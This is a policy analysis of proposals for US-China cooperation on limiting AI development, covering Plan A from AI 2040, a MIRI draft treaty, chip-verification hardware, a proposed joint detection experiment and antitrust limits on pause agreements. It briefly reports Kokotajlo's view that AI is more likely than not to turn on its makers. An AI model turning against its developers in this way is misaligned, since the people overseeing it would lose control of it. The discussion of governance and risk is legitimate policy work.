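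The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants governments to prepare for limits that they may never adopt. It recommends that Washington use the existing dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Countries with national AI institutes would build the technical capacity together. The Brookings plan, by contrast, would keep anything resembling arms control out of the dialogue. IFP has the better argument on timing. Research on sensors commits neither government to a limit, and if the two governments put it off until they trust each other, they will get the tools years after they need them.

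Plan A is much more ambitious. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends it through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, described its four principles. Governments would slow AI research to a more normal pace, make companies publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the slowdown reversible. Under the last principle, if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy any data centres built since it began. Otherwise a renewed race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one.

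Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would check that it did. The plan estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. It also estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. That looks optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5 percent of the world's chips, or roughly a million, to remain untraced. Even 1 percent would be about 200,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two weeks.

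Kokotajlo answers that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is a fair reply while the open projects are still advancing, since the secret project would have far fewer chips. It is weaker for the mid-2030s, when Plan A would halt the open projects at the level of top human experts and a hidden project could slowly overtake them. Plan A's designers themselves give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does.

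The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, would go furthest. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research until superintelligence could be built safely, while leaving today's AI services available. The table compares the six proposals. The last column is partly a judgement, because most of the proposals include little about costs.

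| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What must come first | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Nothing | Nobody | Regular meetings with the right experts | Some testing methods |
| Sheehan | Nothing jointly | Each side's experts form their own view | The same, with care over techniques that add capability | Some safety research |
| Shih and colleagues | Whatever the two governments choose | Depends on the method | Joint research on tools that both trust | Little until they choose a limit |
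| IFP | Nothing yet; guidelines for rapid AI progress | National AI institutes could help | The guidelines and verification tools | Some information about AI progress |
| Plan A | The pace of AI research, and new open-weight models | Each state regulates; the others verify | A chip inventory and verification devices | US: much of its lead. China: its open-model strategy. Both: research secrets |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research | A central body, plus American and Chinese teams | A chip register and inspectors | US: the chance to extend its lead. China: the chance to overtake. Both: stronger AI |

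Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would fall mainly on China. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and that Beijing uses them to spread its technology abroad. They expect China to see any pressure on open models as a hidden attempt to hold it back.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see and control computing power but contains no real procedures for making decisions together. If American experts thought a new training method was safe and Chinese experts disagreed, either side could veto it by halting the chips, but they would have no way to settle the question. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the way American and Soviet staff worked together in the Second World War, coordinating constantly without trusting each other. But they had a common enemy, which made it easier to agree on what to do next.

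### Why a deal may be out of reach

The American lead in AI is the hardest obstacle to an agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the lead would look to Beijing like containment, so the two governments could find no acceptable terms even if both feared AI.

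Suppose the United States and China measure every gain and loss in months of lead. If the United States values the extra safety from a deal at 3 months, it will give up at most 3 months of its lead. If China values the extra safety at 2 months but counts accepting limits and inspections as a loss of 6, it needs to gain at least 4 months, so no deal is possible. If better verification tools expose fewer secrets and cut China's loss from 6 months to 4, China needs only 2 months, and any figure between 2 and 3 would suit both sides. A frightening accident could have a similar effect. If it raised the value of safety by one month for each country while China's loss stayed at 6, China would need 3 months and the United States would offer up to 4.

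These numbers are invented, but they show why verification research can matter even when the main disagreement is political. The right tools reduce what each side sacrifices by accepting a deal, though they cannot help if one side wants the whole lead whatever the consequences.

Kokotajlo has two replies about the lead. He thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers under current conditions, in which case the winner of the race gains nothing. He also thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so the United States could regulate its own companies first, which would also slow China, and then invite China to match the rules. There is some evidence of this dependence. On 8 September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models (The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing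 would matter' if China wins the AI race*). But a government that relied on this theory to slow down would take a large risk, because Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries.

Another obstacle is that China distrusts American hardware. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and Plan A would eventually let Washington use software in AI chips to stop them from running. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own.

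Engineers have proposed designs that partly address the two countries' distrust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one that, like the gateway device for data centres, needs no chip that both sides trust. Lawfare makes a similar case for cryptographic proofs. Beijing would probably accept a glass splitter on a cable more readily than a remote off-switch. These designs still need full-scale tests.

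Earlier agreements have also left both governments wary. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither country would hack companies to steal trade secrets "with the intent" of helping its own firms. Kimmel recalls that the agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He also doubts that China will accept limits on AI while it is behind, since it seems to be seeking parity in nuclear weapons before it negotiates over them.

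Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. One was made up of seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and the other of six people who work on AI safety or unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. Thirteen people from one diplomat's network are a tiny sample, but the gap is worth taking seriously because the more pessimistic group has direct experience of talks with Chinese officials.

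The 2015 failure is a stronger reason to avoid vague promises than to avoid promises altogether. Inspectors cannot observe intent, so a government that wanted to avoid a repeat would begin with claims about hardware, which inspectors can check by counting chips. Even so, negotiators might repeat the test-ban compromise of 1963, which War on the Rocks treats as a warning, and leave out whatever is hardest to verify, such as military models.

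Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Judging by the three summits, his forecast seems right for the next year or so. It may not hold after a serious accident, which is the main reason to have tested tools ready.

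### Joint experiments

An AI version of the US-Soviet nuclear test experiment of 1988 could be far smaller than the original and would not need access to either country's data centres. The two governments could rent space in a third country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and install 128 Nvidia chips and a similar number from Huawei. They would need both types because a detector that works on one may fail on the other. At $2 an hour per chip, the Nvidia half would cost about $184,000 a month to run.

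One team would operate the cluster and declare that it was only answering questions with a public model. During hours chosen in advance and recorded in a sealed list, it would secretly train another model. The other team would try to identify those hours from power readings and network traffic, and then the teams would swap roles. If the verifiers caught all of 50 hidden runs, their true miss rate could still be as high as 6 percent. They would have to catch 300 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent. With one-hour runs, that would take less than two weeks of computing, plus time for runs without hidden training to measure false alarms.

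Later rounds could let the operators tamper with the sensors and let the verifiers try to steal a planted secret. The second test matters as much as the first, since both governments need to know what an inspector could steal. Using a public model and made-up secrets would limit the damage if either side succeeded.

A shared cluster would probably need a licence from the American government, because the controls it tightened in November are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. Neither government appears to have announced an experiment of this kind.

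Companies could run similar pilots. Chinese developers have an advantage because anyone can download most of their models. An American verifier could re-run a sample of a Chinese company's declared answers without asking for secret weights, and an American company could offer the same test with one of its own open models. The pilot would show whether the records, sampling and repeated calculations work across two languages and two kinds of hardware, but not how either company treats its best private model.

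Developers could also publish more about their progress. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a version of the IFP proposals, argues that leading companies in both countries already understand general measurements of AI capability well, so publishing them would be unlikely to change who is ahead. That may be true of industry averages, but a single company's latest figures are more sensitive.

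California might start cooperating with China before the federal government does. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try out cooperation first and build trust. The US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, but California has signed non-binding memoranda with Chinese authorities on climate change. A similar memorandum could cover exchanges between researchers, but it could not promise access to a national laboratory or relax export controls.

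### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

American AI companies that agree with each other to slow down before their government tells them to may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI companies agree to delay their next models, customers get weaker products than competition would have given them. The Justice Department, which Trump called "our guardrail" on AI in his September post, can sue over such agreements. Customers can also sue, and can claim three times their losses.

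Safety alone is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress, not a trade group, should decide whether competition is too dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, under an arrangement that included joint research. AI companies would have better reasons for delay, but a court would notice that they would also save a great deal of money by racing less.

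Companies would face much less legal risk testing verification tools together than agreeing on a limit. An American law on joint research requires courts to weigh the research's benefits, and it caps damages at actual losses if the participants notify the government. The companies would still have to avoid exchanging prices, release dates and spending plans. An independent auditor could collect the sensitive records and report only whether each company's declaration was correct. This would protect secrets from a rival state and make collusion harder.

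The law on restraint of trade applies to agreements, so a company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait. A public offer to pause if competitors do the same is harder to classify, because it may be an honest statement of policy but a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan, but its answer does not stop customers from suing.

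The safest course is for companies to ask the government for a common rule, as the employees' letter did in July. Courts have long protected competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. If Congress then limited training, each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with the others.

A pilot with a Chinese company would also fall under Chinese law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, but exempts some agreements that serve the public interest. A Chinese AI company would be very unlikely to join such a pilot without Beijing's approval, so the government would probably settle the legal question before the company signed.
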